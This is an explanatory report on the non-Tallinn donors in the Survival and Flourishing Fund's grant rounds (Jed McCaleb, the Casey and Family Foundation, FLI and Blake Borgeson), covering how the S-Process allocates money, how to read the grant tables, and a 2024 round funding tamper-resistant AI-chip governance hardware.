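# Donors other than Jaan Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds

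## How SFF rounds work and whose money they distribute

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic organisation that collects funding applications, has a changing group of outside evaluators assess them, and passes the assessments to donors, who decide how much to give. Most recipients work on existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and especially on risks from artificial intelligence. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". In its guidance for applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) states that it "is not the grantmaking entity" and that another body pays out the money and sets any reporting requirements.

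Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has supplied most of the money. Other donors have joined him in some rounds: Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation in 2020–2021, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Blake Borgeson in 2023–2024, and Dustin Moskovitz in the 2026 round. SFF calls each donor in a round a Funder and each evaluator a Recommender.

SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk. Tallinn had given BERI the money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its evaluation method. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is a charitable account whose holder recommends grants for the sponsoring charity to pay. A company called Survival and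 Flourishing Corp (SFC) builds the evaluation software and runs SFF's operations.

### The S-Process

SFF allocates grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". A round opens with a call for applications. Five or six Recommenders (twelve in 2024) then read the applications, and each enters a marginal value function for each applicant, which estimates how much good the next dollar would do given how many dollars the applicant already has. The curve slopes downwards because the first dollars may keep a project running, while later ones buy extras. In the software of late 2021, a Recommender shaped the curve with three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends in between.

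Funders likewise enter a value function for each Recommender, which expresses how much the next dollar is worth if that Recommender directs it. They do not have to score applicants themselves. A Funder who trusts one Recommender far more than the others will have that Recommender direct most of the money.

The software then runs the simulation. The algorithm takes the Recommenders in turn, each time assigning a small amount of money to the applicant that Recommender values most at that moment (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In late 2021 the amount was $1,000. After a first run, the Recommenders meet and choose topics to discuss by approval voting, in which each person may vote for as many topics as they like. They debate them, revise their curves and run the simulation again. Their figures become final at the end of the last meeting.

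Funders make their decisions last. Oliver Habryka, who built the S-Process in collaboration with SFF, described this step to Austin Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*. A Funder uses a slider to set the total at zero, one, two or three million dollars, and can see which grants each further million would add. Habryka thinks the order matters because it gives someone a reason to look for gaming. A Recommender might rank a good applicant low, expecting a colleague to fund it, and a Funder who reads the evaluations can mark that Recommender down. A Funder who dislikes the quality of the reasoning can also leave most of the money unspent.

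One enthusiastic Recommender is enough to get an applicant funded, and SFF warns that its lists do not represent the group's average opinion. To partly offset this, in 2024 it added a "synthetic mean Recommender" that averages all the Recommenders' functions with equal weights. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), this artificial Recommender accounted for $1.69 million in recommendations, including the full amounts for three applicants (Pour Demain, The Future Society and Columbia University's History Lab). Recommenders have also had ways to object to individual grants. In the second half of 2020, any Recommender could veto the public endorsement of a grant, though a Funder could still make the grant without it appearing on the list. By 2022 SFF had switched to asterisks, each marking one Recommender's public objection.

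Applicants can receive money outside the simulation in two ways. SFF's "Speculation Grantors" can approve fast grants, called Speculation Grants, while a round is still running. In total, the applicant receives whichever is larger, the Speculation Grant or the amount the simulation later recommends. Funders may also ignore the simulation's results. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before the round had finished, and the S-Process then recommended $223,000.

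### An invented example

Suppose two Recommenders, Ames and Boyd, evaluate three applicants: a laboratory, an institute and a journal. For simplicity, applicants receive money in slices of $100,000. Each Recommender scores the first, second and third slice that each applicant might receive.

| Applicant | Ames's scores | Boyd's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 7, 4 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Institute | 8, 5, 2 | 6, 3, 1 |
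| Journal | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

Two Funders, Cole and Diaz, have $400,000 each, and the software allocates each Funder's money separately. Cole trusts Ames more than Boyd, so sends $300,000 through Ames and $100,000 through Boyd, to be allocated in slices of $100,000. Ames goes first and funds the laboratory, whose first slice Ames scores at 10. Boyd funds the journal, scored at 9, and has nothing left. Ames scores a second slice for the laboratory at 7 and a first slice for the institute at 8, so funds the institute next. Ames's last slice goes to the laboratory. Cole's suggested grants are $200,000 to the laboratory and $100,000 each to the institute and the journal.

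Diaz has Boyd allocate all the money. Boyd gives the first two slices to the journal (valued at 9 and 7), the third to the institute (6) and the fourth to the journal (5, compared with 4 for a first slice to the laboratory). Diaz's suggested grants are therefore $300,000 to the journal, $100,000 to the institute and nothing to the laboratory.

Everyone's opinions of the applicants are the same in both runs. The laboratory gets $200,000 or nothing depending on which Recommender the Funder believes, while the institute, which is neither Recommender's favorite, gets $100,000 both times. Diaz can still pull the slider back to $300,000, in which case the journal loses its third slice and the institute keeps its grant. Outside funding also matters. If the laboratory had already held $100,000 at the start of Cole's run, Ames's score for it would have begun at 7, and Ames's first slice would have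 gone to the institute.

### Who chooses the Recommenders

A Funder can only distribute trust among a round's participants, so choosing the participants is also a form of power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists three Funders for the second half of 2021: Tallinn, McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation. Tallinn picked the candidate participants for that round, either with some input from the other two or because they had left the choice to him. He looked for a variety of views and a mix of old and new participants, and made part of the final selection at random.

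How far this held in later rounds is less certain. In 2026 Habryka was planning a rival process, and he agreed when Chen suggested that Habryka wanted Funders besides Tallinn to contribute money and help select Recommenders. Offering this as an improvement suggests that SFF's other Funders did not already do it freely.

SFF's managers also have influence. Habryka complained that they expect every Recommender to read every application, which keeps specialists from concentrating on what they know. He also objected that they stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations in the 2026 round, which by his rough guess delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding. Habryka has a competing product to promote, but he knows the process from the inside, and his complaint concerns a stage before any Funder adjusts the slider.

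### Reading the grant table

SFF publishes a table of the grants it has recommended, with the round, the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the payment, and the purpose. It labels each round by year and by half or quarter, so 2023-H2 is the second half of 2023. Where the "Source" column has two names, the amounts follow in the same order. For example, the 2023-H2 entry for the research group AI Impacts lists "FLI and Jaan Tallinn" and "$162,000 and $179,000", so FLI gave $162,000. The receiving charity is often only a host for the organisation being funded, as when grants for the web forum LessWrong went to the Center for Applied Rationality. Since 2025, a double dagger has marked matching pledges, which a Funder pays only if the recipient raises outside money.

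SFF's table lists the amount received for some grants and the amount recommended for others. For a laboratory at the Australian National University in 2024, it lists the $480,000 the laboratory received as a Speculation Grant, although the S-Process recommended only $32,000. For Tegmark's group in 2023-H2, it lists the recommended $223,000 and omits the $1 million Tallinn actually gave. Totals computed from the table are therefore approximate, and those below use the table as it stood in mid-November 2026.

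Some apparently separate donors were funded wholly or largely by Tallinn. The most prominent is "SFF DAF", which appears from 2019 to 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) also lists SFF itself among the Funders, with its own statement of priorities. The account held money that Tallinn had given to BERI and BERI had passed on. BERI gave about $2 million, but the SFF DAF rows add up to $2.88 million. The gap may be wider, because the table shows only $0.92 million for the last quarter of 2019, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts that round at $2.01 million. SFF's account of its origins mentions no second donor. Tallinn may well have added the extra money himself, but its source remains unidentified.

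"SAF" appears once, beside a 2020-H2 grant of $218,000 to the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists the same grant under "SFF", and its only Funders are Tallinn, McCaleb and SFF itself, so "SAF" was not a fourth donor. It could be a typo or the name of another account, since SFF sometimes sends grants through donor-advised funds other than its own.

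SFC, the software company, is a channel for Tallinn's money. When SFF first accepted applications from for-profit companies, in 2023-H2, it expected most or all grants to them to come "from Jaan Tallinn via SFC" (*SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement*, 2023). A working spreadsheet for the 2024 round also listed SFC as the source of two grants, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and to Foxglove, a British legal campaign group. The published results list both under Tallinn's name. The Action Fund is an advocacy body and Foxglove is a community interest company, so SFC was probably used here because a charitable account cannot easily pay such recipients.

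The largest sum of this kind is the $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Habryka helped to start and that ran alongside SFF's 2023-H2 round with different Recommenders. SFF included it in the announced total of $21.29 million at Tallinn's request. The money was Tallinn's. SFF listed the Lightspeed grants in a column headed "Jaan Tallinn via LSG". It also called him the "largest Funder" of Lightspeed, so there may have been smaller ones, but their money would not belong in that column. SFF set its own grant amounts after Lightspeed's and included the Lightspeed grants in its simulation so that an applicant to both would not receive too much.

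The public table omits most of the Lightspeed money. Its rows for 2023-H2 add up to $11.2 million, about half the announced figure. About $2 million of Lightspeed money is included in rows listed under Tallinn's name. The other $7.6 million, which went out in a first instalment or to projects that SFF left off the table, does not appear. The remaining $2.5 million of the gap is the amount by which Speculation Grants and Tallinn's gift to MIT exceeded the recommendations.

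### Rounds with Tallinn as the only Funder

In five rounds every row of the table has Tallinn as its source.

| Round | Total of the rows |
|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | $8.7 million |
| 2022-H2 | $9.5 million |
| 2023-H1 | $20.1 million |
| 2024 (main round) | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $34.3 million |

Together they come to $92.5 million, including $9.4 million in matching pledges, all in 2025. SFF's announced totals for the first three rounds are between $0.5 million and $1 million above or below these sums. The 2024 entry excludes a smaller round that SFF ran that year for security hardware on AI chips, in which FLI and Borgeson took part. Tallinn also paid for all 28 grants, worth $16.6 million, that SFF lists under its Initiative Committee in 2024. That committee picks recipients without taking applications, so there was no round for other Funders to join.

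A Funder could in principle take part in a round, see the results and give nothing, and would then not appear in the table. SFF named no such Funder in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) presented the first round's results as the outcome of a process "for Funder Jaan Tallinn", and its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) uses the same phrase for the second.

The calls for applications leave a small doubt about whether the 2022 rounds had more than one Funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) and *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) both refer to "our largest Funder in this round", which would normally imply a smaller one. The words are probably left over from the year before. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2021) has almost the same sentence, which fitted that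 round because SFF was inviting applications on behalf of both Tallinn and McCaleb. Calls are a poor guide to who ends up paying in any case. SFF mentioned only Tallinn and itself when it opened the 2020-H2 round, but McCaleb had also become a Funder by the time it published the results.

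## Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation, 2020–2021

Jed McCaleb is an American programmer who founded Mt. Gox, an early bitcoin exchange, and sold it in 2011. He later co-founded Ripple and Stellar, two payment networks with their own cryptocurrencies. Most of his fortune came from XRP, Ripple's currency. He received billions of units as a founder and sold them over the following years.

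McCaleb was a Funder in four consecutive Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) rounds, starting with the first round of 2020. His 23 grants in SFF's table total $993,000, about 4% of the money in those rounds.

| Round | McCaleb's grants | McCaleb's total | Tallinn's total | All sources | McCaleb's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-H1 | 10 | $250,000 | $920,000 | $1.82 million | 14% |
| 2020-H2 | 5 | $250,000 | $2.71 million | $3.61 million | 7% |
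| 2021-H1 | 7 | $243,000 | $9.51 million | $9.76 million | 2.5% |
| 2021-H2 | 1 | $250,000 | $8.86 million | $9.61 million | 2.6% |

The totals for all sources include $650,000 from SFF's own account in each 2020 round and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation in 2021-H2.

McCaleb seems to have set aside $250,000 for each round. The missing $7,000 in 2021-H1 may be a grant that fell through or never reached the public list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) warns of both possibilities, since any Recommender could still veto the endorsement of a grant. McCaleb's share of the money fell from one-seventh in the first round to about one-fortieth in the last, even though he gave no less, because Tallinn's giving grew almost tenfold.

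### Where McCaleb's grants went

In the 2020-H1 round, McCaleb made ten grants of $10,000 to $50,000. The largest went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control, received $40,000. LessWrong, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, received $30,000 each.

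Funding in the next round was far more concentrated. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley, received $144,000, and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative received $56,000. The remaining $50,000 went to the Center for Applied Rationality, the RadicalxChange Foundation and The Roots of Progress, a project on the history of technology.

AI Impacts, which researches the likely course of AI development, received the largest grant in 2021-H1, $82,000. New Science Research, a life sciences non-profit, received $51,000, and Expii, an online education company, received $41,000. Four grants of $21,000 or less made up the rest. In 2021-H2, McCaleb gave the full $250,000 to a collaboration through which BERI supports the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

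That last grant looks more like McCaleb's own choice than a result of the simulation. At $1,000 a turn, the software would have had to allocate money to CHAI 250 times in a row. This could happen if McCaleb trusted one Recommender who rated CHAI far above everything else, but a Funder who wanted to support CHAI could also have done so in the final adjustments.

### Overlap with Tallinn

Tallinn funded the same recipient in the same round for 22 of McCaleb's 23 grants. The exception is a $10,000 grant to the Future of Humanity Foundation in 2020-H1. One of the 22 is debatable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table lists both men as funders of the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021-H1, but when the fund announced the results, it described Tallinn's $253,000 as support for two researchers working with the centre, Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart.

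The overlap is not very revealing, because Tallinn funded most recipients and almost any other Funder choosing from the same list would have shared some with him. He supported 13 of the 14 recipients in 2020-H1, 16 of the 21 in 2020-H2 and, if the Trager and Barnhart grant counts as a grant to the centre, every recipient in both 2021 rounds.

Tallinn and McCaleb differed much more in how they divided their money than in which organizations they funded. In 2020-H1 Tallinn gave 30% of his money to MIRI and 10% to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, while McCaleb gave them 16% and 20%. Each gave 80,000 Hours $30,000, although Tallinn gave almost four times as much overall. From its own account, which held mostly or only Tallinn's money, SFF gave 80,000 Hours another $120,000 and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute nothing.

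McCaleb's and Tallinn's giving differed more in 2020-H2. Topos received $144,000 from McCaleb and $151,000 from Tallinn, which was 58% of McCaleb's total but less than 6% of Tallinn's. McCaleb gave nothing to CHAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute, which received Tallinn's three largest grants, totaling $1.67 million.

McCaleb may therefore have trusted different Recommenders than Tallinn did. The difference in budgets could also explain part of the gap. A Funder with $250,000 pays only for the grants that its trusted Recommenders value most at the start, while one with ten times as much also funds grants further down the list, including those to organisations that can absorb large sums. So two Funders with identical opinions could divide their money in quite different proportions. Telling the two explanations apart would require the trust settings, which SFF does not publish.

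### What Tallinn might have given instead

Topos received $295,000 in 2020-H2, with $151,000 from Tallinn and $144,000 from McCaleb. Without McCaleb's grant, Tallinn might still have given $151,000, leaving Topos with about half as much. Or Tallinn might have given the full $295,000, in which case McCaleb's grant made no difference to Topos but left Tallinn with $144,000 for other purposes. SFF's table doesn't show which would have happened, because it lists only the final amounts and not the alternatives that the software simulated.

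The announcement does not settle the question, but a few details favour the second possibility. McCaleb's two largest grants went to Topos and the CHAI collaboration, and Tallinn gave each nearly the same amount as McCaleb did ($248,000 in CHAI's case), as would happen if two Funders were sharing a cost. The Survival and Flourishing Fund described both Topos grants as "conditional support", a label it used for no other grant in that round, but did not state the condition. If each grant depended on the other, Topos might have received much less without McCaleb.

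Tallinn could also have given more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute at most $1.5 million in 2020-H1 and $3 million in 2020-H2. Both rounds exceeded those amounts, and would have even without McCaleb's $250,000.

McCaleb's main recipients show no lasting loss of funding after his last grant. This is only a rough test of whether they had depended on him, because Tallinn's giving was growing fast in these years and could have made up for the loss of McCaleb's grants. Tallinn alone gave Topos $450,000 in 2021-H2 and just over $1 million across the two rounds of 2022. AI Impacts, which had received $303,000 from the two Funders together in 2021-H1, got $546,000 from Tallinn in 2022-H2. The CHAI collaboration received nothing in the first round of 2022, $168,000 in the second, and $631,000 in early 2023. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's funding dropped to $48,000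 in 2021-H1 and $15,000 in 2022-H1, but its decline began while McCaleb was still a Funder, and Tallinn had given it $209,000 in a round when McCaleb gave it nothing.

### The Casey and Family Foundation

SFF's table lists one grant from the Casey and Family Foundation, which gave $500,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021-H2. Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. Tallinn gave Lightcone $380,000 in the same round, so the foundation supplied 57% of the total. The foundation's grant was twice what McCaleb gave in the whole round.

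The foundation may have joined late, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund named only Tallinn and McCaleb as its partners when it invited applications that summer. Habryka was also one of the round's six Recommenders. The rules barred Recommenders from funding organisations where they had a conflict of interest, so one of the other five must have recommended the grant or the foundation must have decided on it itself. The round sum and single recipient suggest a deliberate choice, as they do for McCaleb's grant to CHAI.

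SFF has not described the foundation, but a Boston charity of the same name files US tax returns. ProPublica's *Casey & Family Foundation*, which reproduces data from those returns, lists four unpaid trustees for 2021: Curtis W. Marble, David C. Marble, Edward S. Heald and Jennifer Hartman. David Marble has been a trustee every year since 2015, the first year for which the data include names. The foundation had $39.5 million in assets at the end of 2021 and paid out $2.7 million that year. It has no connection with the much larger Annie E. Casey Foundation.

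The main reason to think the Boston foundation is SFF's donor is its name. Most of its giving has little to do with AI. Grantable's *The Casey & Family Foundation* (2026), a profile drawn from the same tax filings, lists its interests as civic engagement, social justice, education and the environment. Some of its grants make the match more plausible. Its largest in 2024, $1 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors that works on AI risk and other dangers. It has also funded recipients in Berkeley, home of the Center for Applied Rationality, which received the payment on Lightcone's behalf.

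If the match is right, the Lightcone grant was unusually large for the foundation and made up about 18% of the money it paid out in 2021. According to Grantable, the foundation's median grant was $50,000, and only about ten of its 104 grants from 2020 to 2024 were as large as $500,000.

The foundation's effect on Lightcone is as hard to isolate as McCaleb's effect on his recipients. Tallinn had given LessWrong $1.06 million in the previous round, more than he and the foundation together gave Lightcone in this one. He could have afforded the full $880,000, and he gave Lightcone $1 million by himself a year later. Lightcone did not again receive most of its SFF money from a donor other than Tallinn until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined.

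### Inside the 2021-H2 round

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was a Recommender in 2021-H2, along with Habryka, the AI researcher Beth Barnes and three anonymous people. His experience suggests that the smaller Funders had little influence on how the round was run. The Recommenders understood their goal, long-term survival and flourishing, mostly as Tallinn would, and he was available to answer their questions. SFF's call for applications had also linked to Tallinn's priorities and no one else's.

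The smaller Funders had the same formal power as Tallinn to decide how much money each Recommender should direct. The most trusted Recommender directed about twice as much as the least trusted, or three times as much counting money that Recommenders chose to send back. But Tallinn supplied 92% of the round's money, so these ratios mainly reflect his judgement, and McCaleb and the foundation could not have changed them much.

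Mowshowitz also thought the round had arguably too much money for the applicants available. Recommenders could return money to the Funders for future rounds by assigning it to an imaginary applicant in the software called "hold". He estimated that any one Recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it. The six together nearly spent everything because each found different applicants worth supporting. An applicant therefore mostly needed a Recommender to think its project was better than doing nothing, and could then expect a grant nearly as large as it could use.

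This matters for judging both smaller donors. An extra $250,000 pays for work that would otherwise not happen when good applicants are short of money, but it is more likely to replace another Funder's money in a round where Recommenders are returning funds. CHAI and Lightcone were well known and strongly supported, so they were unlikely to be left out.

The argument is weaker for 2020, when the first round had less than a fifth as much money and McCaleb supplied a seventh of it. If his donations ever funded something that SFF's other money would not have covered, it was probably then, in small grants such as the $10,000 to the Future of Humanity Foundation.

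Mowshowitz would have welcomed a second Funder with a different outlook. He objected that most of the round's grants went to organisations identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He blamed shared reputations and assumptions among the Recommenders. He counted Lightcone among those organisations, so the foundation's grant added to the concentration. CHAI, a university research centre, fits the description less well. Neither donor used the round to support an organisation that Tallinn had not funded.

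### McCaleb after SFF

McCaleb has made no recorded grants through SFF since 2021. He has since given mainly through two organisations of his own, the Astera Institute and the Navigation Fund. He and Seemay Chou co-founded Astera at about the time he was taking part in SFF's rounds. In *Sharpening Astera’s focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) look back on five years of testing ways to fund and build ambitious technical work. Chou runs Astera's foundation, and McCaleb leads its work on neuroscience and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks).

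Astera has far more money than McCaleb ever put into SFF, but little of its spending can be identified as AI safety work. The grantmaker database Granted lists four Astera grants in tax records from 2020 to 2024, totalling $83.3 million, but does not break the total down by purpose. The largest was $45.5 million. In AI safety, Astera mainly supports Simplex, a group that studies how neural networks represent the world internally. SFF has also funded Simplex, with $74,000 from Tallinn in 2024 and a larger joint grant from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026.

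The Navigation Fund began in November 2023 with plans to give away $20 million a year. EA Forum's *The Navigation Fund* describes this money as spread over several causes, but cites a recruitment notice that promised the full amount for AI safety. The first description is more likely to be right, because the fund's other interests at launch included farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform. Even if only a quarter of the money went to AI safety, that would have been $5 million a year, five times what McCaleb gave through SFF in two years.

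The $20 million a year for AI safety may never have arrived. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that it "seems to have not materialized" and that the fund's website no longer mentions it. Manifund is not always reliable on donor history, since it calls SFF's 2026 round the first with more than one Funder, overlooking every round McCaleb joined. The Navigation Fund has probably given something, because some people in the field had heard in late 2024 that it was starting to make larger grants. There is no reliable current figure for AI safety grants from either organisation.

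Neither McCaleb nor SFF appears to have given a public reason for his departure. The timing suggests he preferred to build institutions with their own staff and priorities. He had little reason to feel unwelcome among SFF's recipients, since Topos Institute's *Supporters* still lists him beside Tallinn as a major donor.

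## The Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson, 2023–2024

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that makes grants, advises governments and campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, above all from AI. It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause in the development of advanced AI, which more than 33,000 people signed. FLI was a Funder in three SFF rounds: both rounds of 2023 and a smaller one on AI hardware in 2024. Its grants in these rounds probably total about $7 million, more than four times what McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation gave together, although SFF's table lists only $2.5 million from FLI.

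Most of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI Shiba Inu coins, another cryptocurrency. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles non-profits, values the gift at $665.8 million. Buterin expected FLI to sell the coins for only $10 million to $25 million, but it raised roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026). Part of the gift serves as an endowment. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists about $625,000 in income and $16.3 million in spending for that year, with the endowment covering the difference. Nearly everything FLI gave through SFF was therefore Buterin's money.

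This makes FLI a separate source of funds, unlike SFF's own account, but not a wholly independent Funder. Tallinn was one of its five founders, according to EA Forum, and has sat on its board ever since. He has also donated to FLI, which received one of his three largest grants in SFF's 2020-H2 round. FLI states on its *Finances* page that its conflict-of-interest rules bind Tallinn as they do the other four directors, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. So Buterin had no say over the money he supplied, while Tallinn, SFF's main Funder, had one vote in five. In the 2023-H2 round, Tallinn funded the MIT group of FLI's president, Max Tegmark, but FLI did not.

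### FLI's uncredited grants in early 2023

Tallinn and FLI were both Funders in 2023-H1, although SFF's table lists Tallinn as the source of every grant. SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names them both but gives a single amount for each recipient, without dividing it between them. FLI seems to have joined late, since SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* mentions only Tallinn.

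FLI's annual report makes it possible to estimate the division. It lists 16 grants to organisations in 2023. Four are the grants that SFF credits to FLI in the second half of the year, and another six closely match SFF's recommendations from the first half.

| Recipient | SFF's recommendation | Speculation Grant already made | FLI's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $2,028,000 | $170,000 | $1,858,000 |
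| Alignment Research Center, Evals team | $3,247,000 | none | $1,401,000 |
| BERI's collaboration with CHAI | $631,000 | $150,000 | $481,000 |
| University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory | $380,000 | none | $380,000 |
| Ought | $358,000 | none | $358,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | none | $22,000 |

In five of the six cases, FLI's grant exactly equals what remained of the recommendation after any Speculation Grant. The exception is the Evals team, which tested AI models for dangerous capabilities. Tallinn would have paid the other $1.85 million in that case. The six grants also add up to exactly $4.5 million, which looks like a budget. FLI did not sort its grants by round, so the match is an inference, but sums as irregular as $481,000 and $358,000 are unlikely to match by coincidence.

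FLI also supported three other recipients from that round. It gave $500,000 each to the AI Objectives Institute and Redwood Research, and $150,000 to the Collective Intelligence Project. None of these amounts matches SFF's figures, so FLI probably made those grants separately.

If the inference is right, FLI supplied 22% of the money in the table for 2023-H1, and Tallinn's contribution falls from $20.1 million to about $15.6 million. FLI would also have been the only donor to Ought, the Chicago laboratory and the Center for AI Safety in that round. FLI joined the round late, which helps explain why SFF distributed about twice the $10 million it had expected, although Tallinn's contribution alone would have exceeded that figure.

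SFF's evaluations would then have guided about 70% of the $8.6 million in grants that FLI listed for 2023. Most of the first-half money went to technical work. FAR AI, which runs AI safety research projects, and the Evals team together received 72% of it.

### Policy groups in the second half of 2023

FLI was a declared Funder from the start of the next round. FLI and Tallinn both provided statements of their priorities for applicants, whereas in 2021 SFF had linked only to Tallinn's. SFF also told for-profit companies that none of their funding would come from FLI.

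FLI made four grants totalling $1.55 million, about 14% of the money in SFF's table for the round. The table understates what Tallinn gave two of the recipients because it omits his larger Speculation Grants and, for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a payment through Lightspeed Grants.

| Recipient | FLI | Tallinn, in SFF's table | Tallinn, with the omitted money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | $60,000 | $803,500 |
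| The Future Society | $365,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | $1,000 | $13,645 |
| AI Impacts | $162,000 | $179,000 | $179,000 |

Three of the four work on policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that helps governments prepare for extreme risks, and The Future Society works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*, the Oxford China Policy Lab studies the global risks of rivalry between the United States and China, especially those involving AI. These choices fit FLI's own work that year, when it was lobbying over the European Union's AI Act and published recommendations for the first international AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in November.

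The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received slightly more from Tallinn than from FLI, although SFF's table attributes at least 93% of the money for each policy group to FLI. The table is roughly right for The Future Society and the Oxford lab.

Tallinn's other grants suggest that FLI's money mattered most to The Future Society. He had given it $84,000 in 2022-H2 and gave it $97,000 in 2024, when FLI was absent from the main round. The 2024 grant depended entirely on the artificial Recommender that averaged everyone's valuations. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had received $908,000 from Tallinn in 2022-H1 and got $1.08 million from him in 2024, so it would probably have found much of its funding without FLI. The Oxford lab falls between them, since Tallinn gave it only $10,000 in 2022-H2 but $219,000 in 2024. FLI may have funded it during a year when he was not yet ready to, or he may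 have held back because FLI was paying.

### Blake Borgeson and the FlexHEG round

In 2024 FLI made many of its grants through its own calls for proposals. It did not join SFF's main round, but FLI's *2024 Grants* confirms that it joined a separate round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which are mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce rules about their use or prove compliance with them. Tallinn was again a Funder, and Blake Borgeson became one for the first time.

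Borgeson co-founded Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which uses large-scale data analysis to discover drugs. Anne Carpenter, a biologist who advises the company, met him and his co-founder Chris Gibson at a conference in October 2013, when they introduced themselves as graduate students (*Anne Carpenter's Vision for Recursion*). Wellfound, a recruitment site, also lists him as a founder of the sign-printing business BuildASign (*Blake Borgeson*). He is a director of MIRI, according to MIRI's *Blake Borgeson*. His grants in the FlexHEG round came to $400,000, while Manifund's *Blake Borgeson* lists three donations totalling $10,980, one of them towards a documentary about SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI law.

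The Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for applications, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), describes how the hardware would work. If several governments agreed to limit the computation used to train any one AI model, each chip in a large data centre would contain a secure processor holding the agreed rules. Every instruction would have to pass through this processor before reaching the part of the chip that does the main calculations, so the processor could stop the chip from taking part in a training run that broke the limit. If sensors detected an attempt to open or alter the device, the chip would disable itself.

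The parties could later change the rules without replacing the hardware, through a cryptographic channel that none of them controlled alone. This is the "flexible" part of the name, and it matters because nobody yet knows which rules future agreements will need. A rule might require a licence for large computations, or a standard set of safety tests during training. The chips would receive rules but send out data only with their owner's permission. In principle, a government could then trust a rival's compliance without inspecting its data centres or keeping a register of its chips.

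The hardest requirement is resistance to attack by a state, though SFF did not ask for chips that no government could break into. Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips, so making each break-in expensive and likely to fail may be enough.

SFF ran the round separately from the main one, with its own deadline and four Recommenders instead of twelve. The subject called for unusual expertise, and the applicants were largely hardware engineers rather than the charities that usually seek SFF's support. SFF wanted documented prototypes within 12 months and was willing to pay extra for earlier delivery. The two named Recommenders were Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah. Mallah had been FLI's principal AI safety strategist in 2023, so FLI could delegate money to someone it already knew well.

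### Who funded which projects

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results under the same title as the call. The nine grants totaled $4.1 million, just above the estimated $1 million to $4 million.

| Recipient | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, security layers | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
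| Earendil, standards infrastructure | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
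| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| Total | $2,699,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $4,099,000 |

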